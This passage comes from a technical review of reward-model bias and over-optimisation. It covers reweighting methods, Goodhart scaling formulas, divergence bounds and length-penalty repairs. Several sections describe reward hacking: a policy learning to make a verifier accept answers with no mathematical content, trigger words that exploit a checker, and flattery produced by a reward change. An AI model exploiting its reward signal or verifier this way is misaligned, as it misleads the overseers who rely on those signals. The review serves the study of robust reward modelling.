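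CausalRM learns which features to treat as irrelevant from the preference labels, through the adversary and the score, without a person specifying them. The two tests cover features that researchers already suspected, and they measure sensitivity on particular data without bounding it.

### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on surface cues

A pair contributes most to a bias when the reward model can get it right by using a superficial cue. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, look for such pairs during training and reduce their influence. Simple rules edit the preferred response, for instance by normalising its formatting or removing stock phrases, and the current reward model scores the edited versions. The sensitivity of the pair is

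s = average change in margin + μ × share of edits that reverse the ranking,

where the changes count as positive whatever their direction and μ sets the penalty for a reversal. The pair's weight in the loss is the larger of 0.1 and 1 − s.

Suppose a pair has a margin of 1.2, and two edits change it to 0.9 and 0.4. The average change is 0.55 and neither edit reverses the ranking, so the pair gets a weight of 0.45. Since s is measured in points, a pair whose margin drops from 10 to 9 gets the minimum weight of 0.1, even though its ranking is far from reversing. The weights therefore depend on the scale of the scores as well as on the reward model's reliance on surface cues.

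DynaCF uses the edited responses only as probes. Its loss has no term that penalises a difference in score between a response and its edited version, whereas a tied pair would penalise that difference. A pair with a low weight still pushes the reward model in the same direction, but less strongly. DynaCF therefore removes some of the incentive to use a cue, but leaves open whether the remaining pairs are enough to separate the cue from quality.

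The developers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on human preferences from HelpSteer3. The table compares them on RM-Bench and adds PRISM for reference, although PRISM used a different base model and data.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 49.8 | 40.5 |
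| Qwen3 8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM | 90.6 | 46.9 | 43.7 |

The results are good evidence that DynaCF reduces reliance on style but doesn't produce invariance. It narrowed the gap for both model sizes without losing accuracy on Easy comparisons, but gaps of 36 and 41 points remained. The larger model with ordinary training had about the same gap as the smaller model with DynaCF, though the larger model was also trained on longer texts. On RewardBench 2, DynaCF raised overall accuracy from 63.5% to 66.1% for the smaller model, but only from 67.9% to 68.0% for the larger one.

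In an ablation with the smaller model, the timing of the sensitivity scores affected accuracy. When Liu and colleagues computed the scores once before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, lower than the 69.0% from ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%. Updating them repeatedly gave between 70.6% and 72.6%, with more frequent updates doing better, and the full method reached 73.1%. A pair's sensitivity thus depends on the reward model's current state, so a developer can't reliably identify harmful pairs by inspecting the data in advance.

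The people who write the editing rules decide which features are irrelevant. After training, surface edits changed margins less and flipped fewer rankings, but the same kinds of edit had determined the weights. RM-Bench is a more independent test because its styles don't come from the rules. Liu and colleagues also point out that they edit only the preferred response, so they don't detect cues in the rejected one.

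If the rules can't produce a valid edit for a pair, that pair gets a sensitivity of zero and keeps its full weight. One rule can remove bold type, but removing flattery that runs through a whole answer usually means rewriting the answer. The cues that are hardest to edit may therefore keep their full influence on training.

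## What does optimisation find that tests miss?

An optimiser keeps the responses that the reward model scores highest. An undeserved high score makes a response more likely to be kept, so optimisation finds these errors far more often than testing on randomly drawn responses does.

As shown earlier, 1,000 test pairs without a reversal still leave room for a failure rate of 0.3%. Suppose 0.3% of a policy's responses to a prompt have a property that triggers a wrongly high score. The chance that best-of-1,000 meets at least one of them is

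1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%.

To be selected, a triggered response must also outscore the others. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger adds 3 points without improving the response. If 0.3% of the policy's responses are triggered, they make up about 4% of the responses selected by best-of-16 and about 69% of those selected by best-of-1,000. If the trigger adds only 1 point, the best-of-1,000 share is about 5%.

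Reinforcement learning can amplify much rarer events. In a run that scores a million responses, a trigger with a probability of one in a million has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. The update may then make it more common in later batches.

Optimisation can exploit a judge's errors even when the policy isn't trying to deceive it. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, had language models write programs, used other language models to judge them, and ran unit tests to see which programs worked. Instructing a model to fool the judge did not raise the judge's scores. But searching honestly written programs for the judge's worst overestimates revealed gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the test results.

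### Why random error only slows progress

Not every error makes optimisation harmful. Let the true reward G and the proxy reward P each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference policy, with correlation ρ. If the two are jointly normal, then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is noise unrelated to P. Best-of-N looks only at P, so the selected response has an average Z of zero. Its expected true reward is therefore ρ times its expected proxy reward. With ρ = 0.5, the true reward rises half as fast as the proxy but never falls.

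An imperfect scorer can need many more samples than a perfect one to achieve the same gain. Best-of-16 with a perfect scorer gains 1.77 standard deviations, and a scorer with ρ = 0.5 needs about 2,900 samples to match that.

The formula depends heavily on assuming normality. In one program-writing task, Reddy M and Karmakar measured a correlation of about 0.50 between a learned scorer's scores and the truth, but at N = 4,096 the scorer achieved only 32% of the gain from a perfect scorer. Language-model judges with a correlation of 0.12 achieved 74% of the perfect scorer's gain at N = 32. Selection depends on the top of the distribution, while a correlation measured on ordinary responses mostly reflects the middle.

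The scorer in the smallest experiment was deliberately shallow. It counted single instructions and pairs of instructions, and learned from 1,000 labelled programs per task. As N grew, the quality of the selected programs peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while the scorer's estimates kept rising. Selecting programs by running them reached 0.83. In a larger version of the task, quality levelled off instead of falling, so how selection fails depends on the setting.

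### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to this rise and fall. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was

- best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the initial rise and β the later decline. For best-of-N, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which the gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning, the same method puts it at about 37% of that distance. Measured in KL divergence, the peaks are at 25% and 14% of the value at which the gain has disappeared.

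The best-of-N formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000 and then checked at N = 60,000, so it was tested as a prediction. The coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, and β was smaller for larger reward models. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues relate α and β to different versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Random noise in the proxy lowers α, as in the normal model above. They attribute β mainly to responses unlike the training data, where a relationship the reward model learned no longer holds. Their example is a reward model that keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

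*Direct alignment* methods train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they over-optimise too, and that the formula used for reinforcement learning fits them well when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Adding a length correction did not remove the decline in judged quality.

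### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows as

√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence.

The theory assumes that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows roughly as √(log M). A separate argument limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, where K is the allowed divergence, regardless of the amount of data. Allowing much more divergence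 than log M therefore brings no further benefit.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and selected among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. With error-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%, so the extra data makes a modest difference.

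For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as its square root (0.990 against 0.992), so the experiment doesn't determine the exact form. The results are also weak evidence about training, because Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training a new one.

The theorem has a more important limit for spurious features. In its construction, the proxy is the best estimate of quality given the data, so extra optimisation leaves the true reward flat instead of lowering it. The responses are also independent, so the reward model can't learn a general rule from them. A learned preference for padding is such a rule, and it applies to responses no one has compared.

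### When a KL penalty helps

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. At any divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty can therefore keep a policy from passing the peak in gold score, but the developer has to know where that peak is. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and SignCert-PO, described earlier, did collapse when the penalty was too weak.

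Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can also fail completely. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the reference policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Scores above a million then have a probability of one in 10¹⁸. A new policy could produce them once in 100,000 responses and otherwise stay the same. Its average score would rise by at least 10 points, but its KL divergence would be only about

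0.00001 × log(10¹³) ≈ 0.0003.

The rarer and higher the extreme scores are, the less the policy has to move from the reference to achieve the same gain in proxy reward. If those scores come from error, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the policy stays arbitrarily close to the reference and the true reward hardly changes.

This trick fails when the tail is light. If the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), gaining 10 points from responses above t requires them to occur with a frequency of about 10/t. Making them that common takes about t nats per occurrence, so the total is close to 10 nats however large t is.

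Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This happens because the formula for the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/β), which splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. Because the error and the true reward are independent, the first factor shifts the policy towards quality just as it would without any error.

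Independence is the doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They give an example in which true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality and its tail is light, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors. However strict the selection, quality does not keep rising. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but with these numbers it works out at 1, the top of the mediocre range.)

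The researchers then looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. Scores for text written by a language model looked approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret for one of the models. A gradient-guided search also found no efficient exploit. Producing its best result 1% of the time would require 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

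The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out a heavy tail. Even light tails would not make a reward model safe. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the declines Gao and colleagues saw come from dependence between error and quality. A spurious feature produces this dependence if a policy can pursue it at the expense of substance.

### A guarantee from correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee that needs no assumption about tails or independence. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys under normal human driving. But when they optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the main road moved quickly while the cars behind them on the ramps waited.

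Their guarantee uses chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. If q is a response's probability under the reference policy and p its probability under the new one,

χ² = sum of (p − q)² / q over all responses.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Rescale the true reward T and the proxy reward P so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference policy. Let r > 0 be their correlation there.
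2. Define the leftover error e = P − rT. On the reference policy, it has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².
3. Under the new policy, the mean of e is the sum of (p − q) × e. Write each term as (√q × e) × ((p − q)/√q). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the sum to √((1 − r²) × χ²).
4. That mean is also the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ) / r.

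Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r = 0.9, and optimisation raises the proxy reward by 1 standard deviation. If the new policy's χ² divergence from the starting policy is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.63 standard deviations. This is the best guarantee available for that proxy gain, which requires a χ² of at least 1. The guarantee falls to zero at χ² = 5.3. At χ² = 6 it is −0.08, so the policy may have become worse.

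Best-of-N sampling shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. For a single prompt with no tied scores, χ² equals (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). The table assumes normal proxy scores and r = 0.9. The last column gives the true gain if the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal.

| N | KL divergence | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain in the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
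| 8 | 1.20 | 3.27 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 15.3 | 2.07 | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31.3 | 2.34 | −0.10 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 3.24 | −7.2 | 2.92 |

The guarantee is gone by N = 64, even though a correlation of 0.9 would be excellent for a reward model. The gap between the last two columns reflects what a developer doesn't know about the errors. If they are harmless noise, best-of-1,000 gains almost three standard deviations, but the correlation doesn't rule out a large loss if the errors are concentrated in the few responses that selection favours.

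Chi-squared divergence grows so fast because it gives heavy weight to rare text that becomes more likely. If a response's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, that adds about 0.16 nats to the KL divergence but 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty would therefore strongly discourage the rare filler sentence in the earlier example.

To use the bound, a developer must know r, which requires measuring the true reward on the reference policy. The optimised policy must also avoid any text that the reference policy would never produce. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some cases the bound can never rise above zero even though a better policy exists, so the method may prevent harm without allowing any improvement.

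In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between random seeds for the KL penalty (0.27). They also chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. They did not train directly on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

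### A better verifier that trained a worse policy

Exploitation also happens on tasks with a clear right answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers. A rule-based program first checked each answer against a reference answer. If it found no match, a small language model (the verifier) decided whether the two were equivalent.

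Fine-tuning the verifier improved its results on a fixed test. Among answers that the program had rejected, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. A developer choosing by these figures would have picked the fine-tuned version.

At each training checkpoint, Huang and colleagues compared the reward with GPT-4o's verdicts on responses to 1,000 training questions. After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, while GPT-4o's verdicts did not improve and later worsened steeply. The policy had learned to get the verifier to accept answers with no mathematical content. At its best checkpoint, the policy averaged 55.6% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original verifier and 55.0% for one trained with the program alone.

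The original verifier had similar weaknesses. In a separate test, one family of misleading openings fooled it 21.7% of the time and the fine-tuned version 35.0% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the original verifier's errors. If so, a training run without reward hacking is evidence only about policies of similar ability. A verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did better, with its reward staying within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training.

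GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on 1,000 answers, but those were ordinary answers. The comparison would miss any exploit that fooled both models.

### Why the error rate is a poor guide

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the errors. A policy can't learn to cause random errors, so they mostly just slow its learning. In one exception, an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

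Errors that a policy can trigger are different, because the policy can learn to exploit them. Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the review, altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any response containing a chosen word. With one such word, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With another, the share stopped rising at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

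The damage followed the product of how often the policy used the word at the start and how much more reward it earned by using it. An ordinary accuracy test measures neither. It averages over all errors, so it could score a checker with one rare but reliable trigger higher than one with many harmless random mistakes.

Whether optimisation exposes a flaw also depends on chance. In a study by Li and colleagues, ten training runs used the same judge and differed only in their random seed, and five of them collapsed on mathematics problems. A developer who had done only one run would have had an even chance of seeing no collapse.

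The best-known commercial case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model so flattering that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes, though each had looked beneficial on its own, had together probably weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

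### Training on the exploits

In adversarial training, a developer uses optimisation to search for responses that the reward model overrates, gives them correct labels, retrains the reward model on them and searches again.

The formula of Gao and colleagues gives a rough idea of what repetition could achieve. Suppose the developer splits optimisation into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up, the total gain is

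d × ( α − β × log(d/k) ).

The peak is then k times as high and k times as far from the starting policy. It can't keep growing with k indefinitely, and they expect the formula to break down when the rounds become very short. The calculation also assumes that each new reward model is as exploitable as the last. The benefit comes from collecting labels on the current policy's outputs, so it ends when the labelling stops.

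Reddy M and Karmakar tested a version of this with programs. In each round, they ran the 32 programs that a learned scorer rated highest out of 512 and added the results to the scorer's training data. When the scorer was not retrained, the quality of the selected programs fell from 0.154 to 0.125 over ten rounds. Retraining also protected the scorer against a directed search for its errors, shrinking the gap between its scores and the truth from about 0.27 to almost zero. This held even when the attacker anticipated the retraining. Labels on programs the scorer had selected were about ten times as useful as labels on random programs.

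The results were less complete under reinforcement learning. With a fixed reward model, the share of programs that worked fell by 90% while the reward kept rising. Retraining the reward model on labels for 10% of the programs kept performance six times as high as with the fixed model. If both figures refer to the same starting level, performance still fell by about 40%.

Labels from a language-model judge helped less than the same number of labels from running the programs. That is a serious limitation for spurious features such as padding or flattery, because no program can test whether a paragraph was worth reading. Those labels have to come from people or other models, which may share the reward model's preference for padding.

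If a search finds no failures in the retrained model, the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to that search. A policy newly trained against the model may still find failures. Retraining also changes scores on texts outside the new training data, so it can introduce errors that the old model didn't have, as fine-tuning did for the verifier above.

A developer could instead monitor the reward model during training and pause training when its scores drift from the truth. Reddy M and Karmakar specified such an alarm before their reinforcement-learning experiment, but it failed its first test.

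## Can tests on fixed data certify that a bias has been removed?

Suppose a developer subtracts length's contribution from a reward model's score, then checks a fixed collection of responses and finds that the score no longer correlates with length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence about any policy later trained on the adjusted score. That policy may improve, get worse, or give overconfident answers instead of long ones. They prove that tests on a fixed collection cannot always distinguish these cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in it.

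### What can happen after a repair

The paper classifies a repair by comparing two policies that start from the same reference policy and have the same β, the weight of the KL penalty. One is optimal for the original score and the other for the repaired score. The classification depends on how the true reward differs between the two policies, and on whether they differ in the average level of any spurious feature other than the one being repaired.

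| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A change in either direction counts. If a repair for length also made the policy less flattering while the true reward stayed flat, the table would class the result as substitution, even though it is an improvement.

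The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution. A score might contain length plus the square of length, with the average length set to zero. This curve falls and then rises as length increases. A straight line fitted to short responses therefore slopes down, and subtracting it makes the score reward length *more*. Lamparth and colleagues work through such a case, keeping the reference policy, the original score and β fixed. A repair fitted to responses of average length lowers the true reward by 0.10, while the same method fitted to much shorter responses raises it by 0.14.

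### How removing one feature can raise another

Take two features, length and stated confidence. Under the reference policy they are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is c. The score is

score = 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence.

For a linear score like this one, optimisation shifts the average of each feature by the covariance matrix times the weights, divided by β. With β = 1, the shifts are

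- length: 1 + 0.5 × c
- confidence: 0.5 + 1 × c

Removing length from the score sets its weight to zero. Confidence then shifts by 0.5 whatever the covariance is.

| Covariance of length and confidence | Shift in confidence before the repair | Shift after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

A negative covariance means that longer responses tend to sound less confident, for instance because they contain more hedges. The original score rewards both length and confidence, but the push towards longer responses slightly more than cancels the push towards confident ones. When the reward for length is removed, the remaining reward pushes the policy towards responses that sound more confident.

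Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving onto another feature, but in the example the weight on confidence stays at 0.5 and the repair removes a counterweight. The policy also moves less overall, with its KL divergence from the reference policy falling from 0.33 to 0.13 nats. A test on fixed data would correctly show that the weight on length is now zero and the weight on confidence is unchanged. If the training code then rescales the repaired scores to their original spread, the shift in confidence grows to about 0.8.

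The sign of the covariance therefore matters, and the evidence on it for length and flattery is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and been judged at fault by other users. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a penalty on length could favour flattery. But when they used the models' separate verdicts on who was at fault, the difference was only 15 characters and not statistically significant. They also cite an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either verbosity or flattery also showed more of the other. If the two do increase together, correcting for length would reduce flattery.

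### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained the small open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response and ran each setting with four random seeds.

They then gave the policies factual questions from TriviaQA and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to check general ability. A third test measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user asked whether it was sure.

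| Measurement | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers given up under pressure | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

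With the 8-point penalty, the changes in the first four rows are statistically significant. Training without a penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length.

The evidence that the penalty did harm is fairly strong, although the size of the harm is uncertain (accuracy was 0.41, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52). The evidence that pressure moved onto confidence is weaker. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but falling accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher stated confidence for only 0.04. The rise in confidence doesn't explain why the policy gives more wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the reward depends more on confidence after the penalty, or whether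 the policy refuses to answer more often.

The strength of the penalty matters too. Ordinary training lengthened the responses by 12 tokens. The 8-point penalty made them 34 tokens shorter than that, or about 22 tokens below their starting length, while the 4-point penalty brought them back to roughly where they started. With the 4-point penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the threshold of statistical significance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to having only four seeds, but it could also mean that a penalty that only undoes the lengthening does little harm.

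The label also depends on which measure stands in for the true reward. The paper used accuracy on TriviaQA. If it had used MMLU instead, the true reward would not have fallen, and the same runs would count as neutral substitution. Strictly, the paper's definition requires measuring the true reward on the training prompts, which were general instructions rather than trivia questions.

In an earlier study, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar length penalty to three other language models with a different reward model, and the quality of the responses, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. The remaining problem was excessive refusals, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. This supports the claim that a length penalty leaves other weaknesses in the reward model, but it doesn't help a developer predict which one the policy will exploit.

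### Four policies with the same test results

Tests on fixed data cannot always distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one. The impossibility theorem holds fixed the audit data, the score before and after the repair, the true reward, the list of features and β, then constructs four reference policies. The repair succeeds under one policy, succeeds with a side effect under another, leads to harmful substitution under a third and leads to overcorrection under the fourth. Every test on the audit data gives the same result for all four policies, including ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with the true reward, and any combination of them.

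The proof extends the example above to three features: length, confidence and quality. The score is their sum and the true reward is quality alone. In the audit data the three are uncorrelated, and the repair removes length from the score. The average of each other feature then changes by minus its covariance with length *under the reference policy*, divided by β. With β = 1:

| Reference policy | Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
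|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data come from somewhere else, so the covariances in the table have no effect on them.

In cases B and C, confidence falls from 1.5 to 1, so the policy in the proof's example of substitution exploits the other spurious feature less than before. The theorem doesn't depend on this drop. If the covariance of length with confidence is −0.5 in both cases, confidence rises from 0.5 to 1 and the changes in true reward stay the same.

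A test that compares only rankings also can't detect a change in the spread of the scores. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread and can widen it. In one example from Lamparth and colleagues, the removed feature had been offsetting two others, so removing it raises the standard deviation of the scores by 26%. If β stays the same, the policy then optimises harder than before.

The theorem establishes that different outcomes can produce identical test results. In an earlier abstract, Lamparth and colleagues left out the "can" and wrote that the outcomes "produce identical observables", which is more than the proof supports. How often this happens is an empirical question, and fixed tests do provide some information. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of noise and optimised policies against each. The rank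 correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. This makes benchmark accuracy useful for choosing between reward models, but it is far from enough to certify one. In a smaller comparison of four reward models by Ivison and colleagues (2024), the one with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest policy, though the policies' average results differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run.

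### The developer knows the reference policy

One objection is that the four cases differ only in the reference policy, and a developer knows which policy they are about to train. They can sample responses from that policy and use them as the audit data. The audit would then detect the covariances in the table and give different results for the four cases.

Lamparth and colleagues accept this and note that the proof relies on audit data from another source. If the audit responses come from the reference policy, the developer can estimate the outcome without training anything. The developer weights each response by exp(score/β), scales the weights to sum to one for each prompt, and takes weighted averages of the true reward and of every feature. Doing this with both the original and the repaired score gives the two changes that define the outcome. Lamparth and colleagues regard this as a test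 on the policy-induced distribution, computed from old samples.

Reweighting works only when optimisation is mild, because a strongly optimised policy writes responses that the reference policy rarely produces. In the length and confidence example with a covariance of −0.6, suppose a developer weights 10,000 responses by the original score. The weighted sample is equivalent to about 5,200 equally weighted responses when β is 1, about 740 when β is 0.5, and less than one when β is 0.25, at which point a handful of extreme responses determine the estimate.

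The theorem is therefore most relevant to public benchmarks, whose responses come from other models. A developer with samples from their own model has better evidence, but still needs the true reward of those samples. If the optimisation is strong, the developer also has to run it and examine the outputs.

### What the sufficient test requires

A second theorem shows that the outcome can be determined if the tester also has the true reward and all the listed features for responses from both optimised policies. The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by averages of these values. The theorem also applies to direct alignment methods, because it needs only the two policies, but the inputs are difficult to get.

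One of them is the true reward, and developers use a reward model so that they don't have to measure it. Measuring it for a few thousand responses at the end of training takes much less work than measuring it for every response along the way, so the requirement could still be met. If developers use another language model to measure it, Lamparth and colleagues recommend one whose instructions are independent of those used to produce the reward.

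The list of features also has to be complete. Otherwise, they write, the test certifies only "no substitution within the measured panel". Length may be missing from the list because it generally doesn't meet their definition of a spurious feature. A fix for flattery that doubled the length of every answer would then count as a clean success as long as the true reward rose. They call the definition conservative because it overlooks some substitution but doesn't report success as failure. They also reply that anyone who sets out to remove a feature has already declared it spurious, so the theorems apply to that person's own list.

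Averages can hide changes as well. If a policy starts giving longer advice and shorter factual answers, its mean response length may stay the same. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the known biases in length, confidence and flattery do show up in averages. That is fair for those three, but less reassuring about biases nobody has found yet. Researchers may have found these three first because they show up in averages.

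The finite-sample version of the test has a more practical flaw. Because no two measured averages are exactly equal, Lamparth and colleagues by default treat a change as zero unless it is statistically significant. Lakens warns against this mistake, which lets a repair pass as free of side effects if the tester measures flattery on too few responses. An equivalence test would avoid it, and Lamparth and colleagues do mention tolerances set as a share of the original level. Testing many features also makes false alarms likely.

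### Two published repairs under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing fixes for length bias. Projection, from *One Bias After Another*, removes a direction from the reward model's internal features. Calibration, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtracts the average score at each length. Calibration almost eliminated the overall correlation between score and length, but slightly increased it among responses to the same prompt.

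A further test covered the answers that the repaired models select. The five reward models chose the best of 64 responses to each of 512 general prompts. The length-adjusted win rates compare these choices with the unrepaired model's, so 50% means no change.

| Measurement | DeBERTa | Allen Llama 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt correlation with length, unrepaired | 0.168 | −0.061 | 0.134 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
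| After projection | 0.005 | −0.011 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| After calibration | 0.048 | −0.099 | −0.065 | −0.138 | −0.228 |
| Win rate after projection (%) | 54.4 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| Win rate after calibration (%) | 50.4 | 48.7 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 51.2 |

Calibration made the selected answers worse for two reward models, better for two, and neither better nor worse for the fifth. The overall correlation, which a fixed test would normally report, does not indicate which models fall into which group. The effects are small, with win rates at most 1.8 points from an even split, and a change in the length of the selected answers can itself shift the win rate.

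After calibration, longer answers tended to score higher on school mathematics for all five models, but lower on the general prompts for four of them. For the Allen model, the share of correct answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Projection did better for four of the five models. But the Allen model had the lowest win rate in the table, 46.2%, after projection, even though its same-prompt correlation had moved almost to zero. Measuring length bias among responses that compete with each other is an improvement, but it didn't predict quality either.

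Three of the five authors also wrote *One Bias After Another*, which introduced projection. They ran calibration at its default strength, as its developers had, although the developers had found that a somewhat higher strength worked better on one benchmark. The re-test also measured no feature other than length, so by the paper's own standard it can't distinguish overcorrection from substitution in the failures, or a clean success from one with a side effect on another feature.

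### What published repairs report

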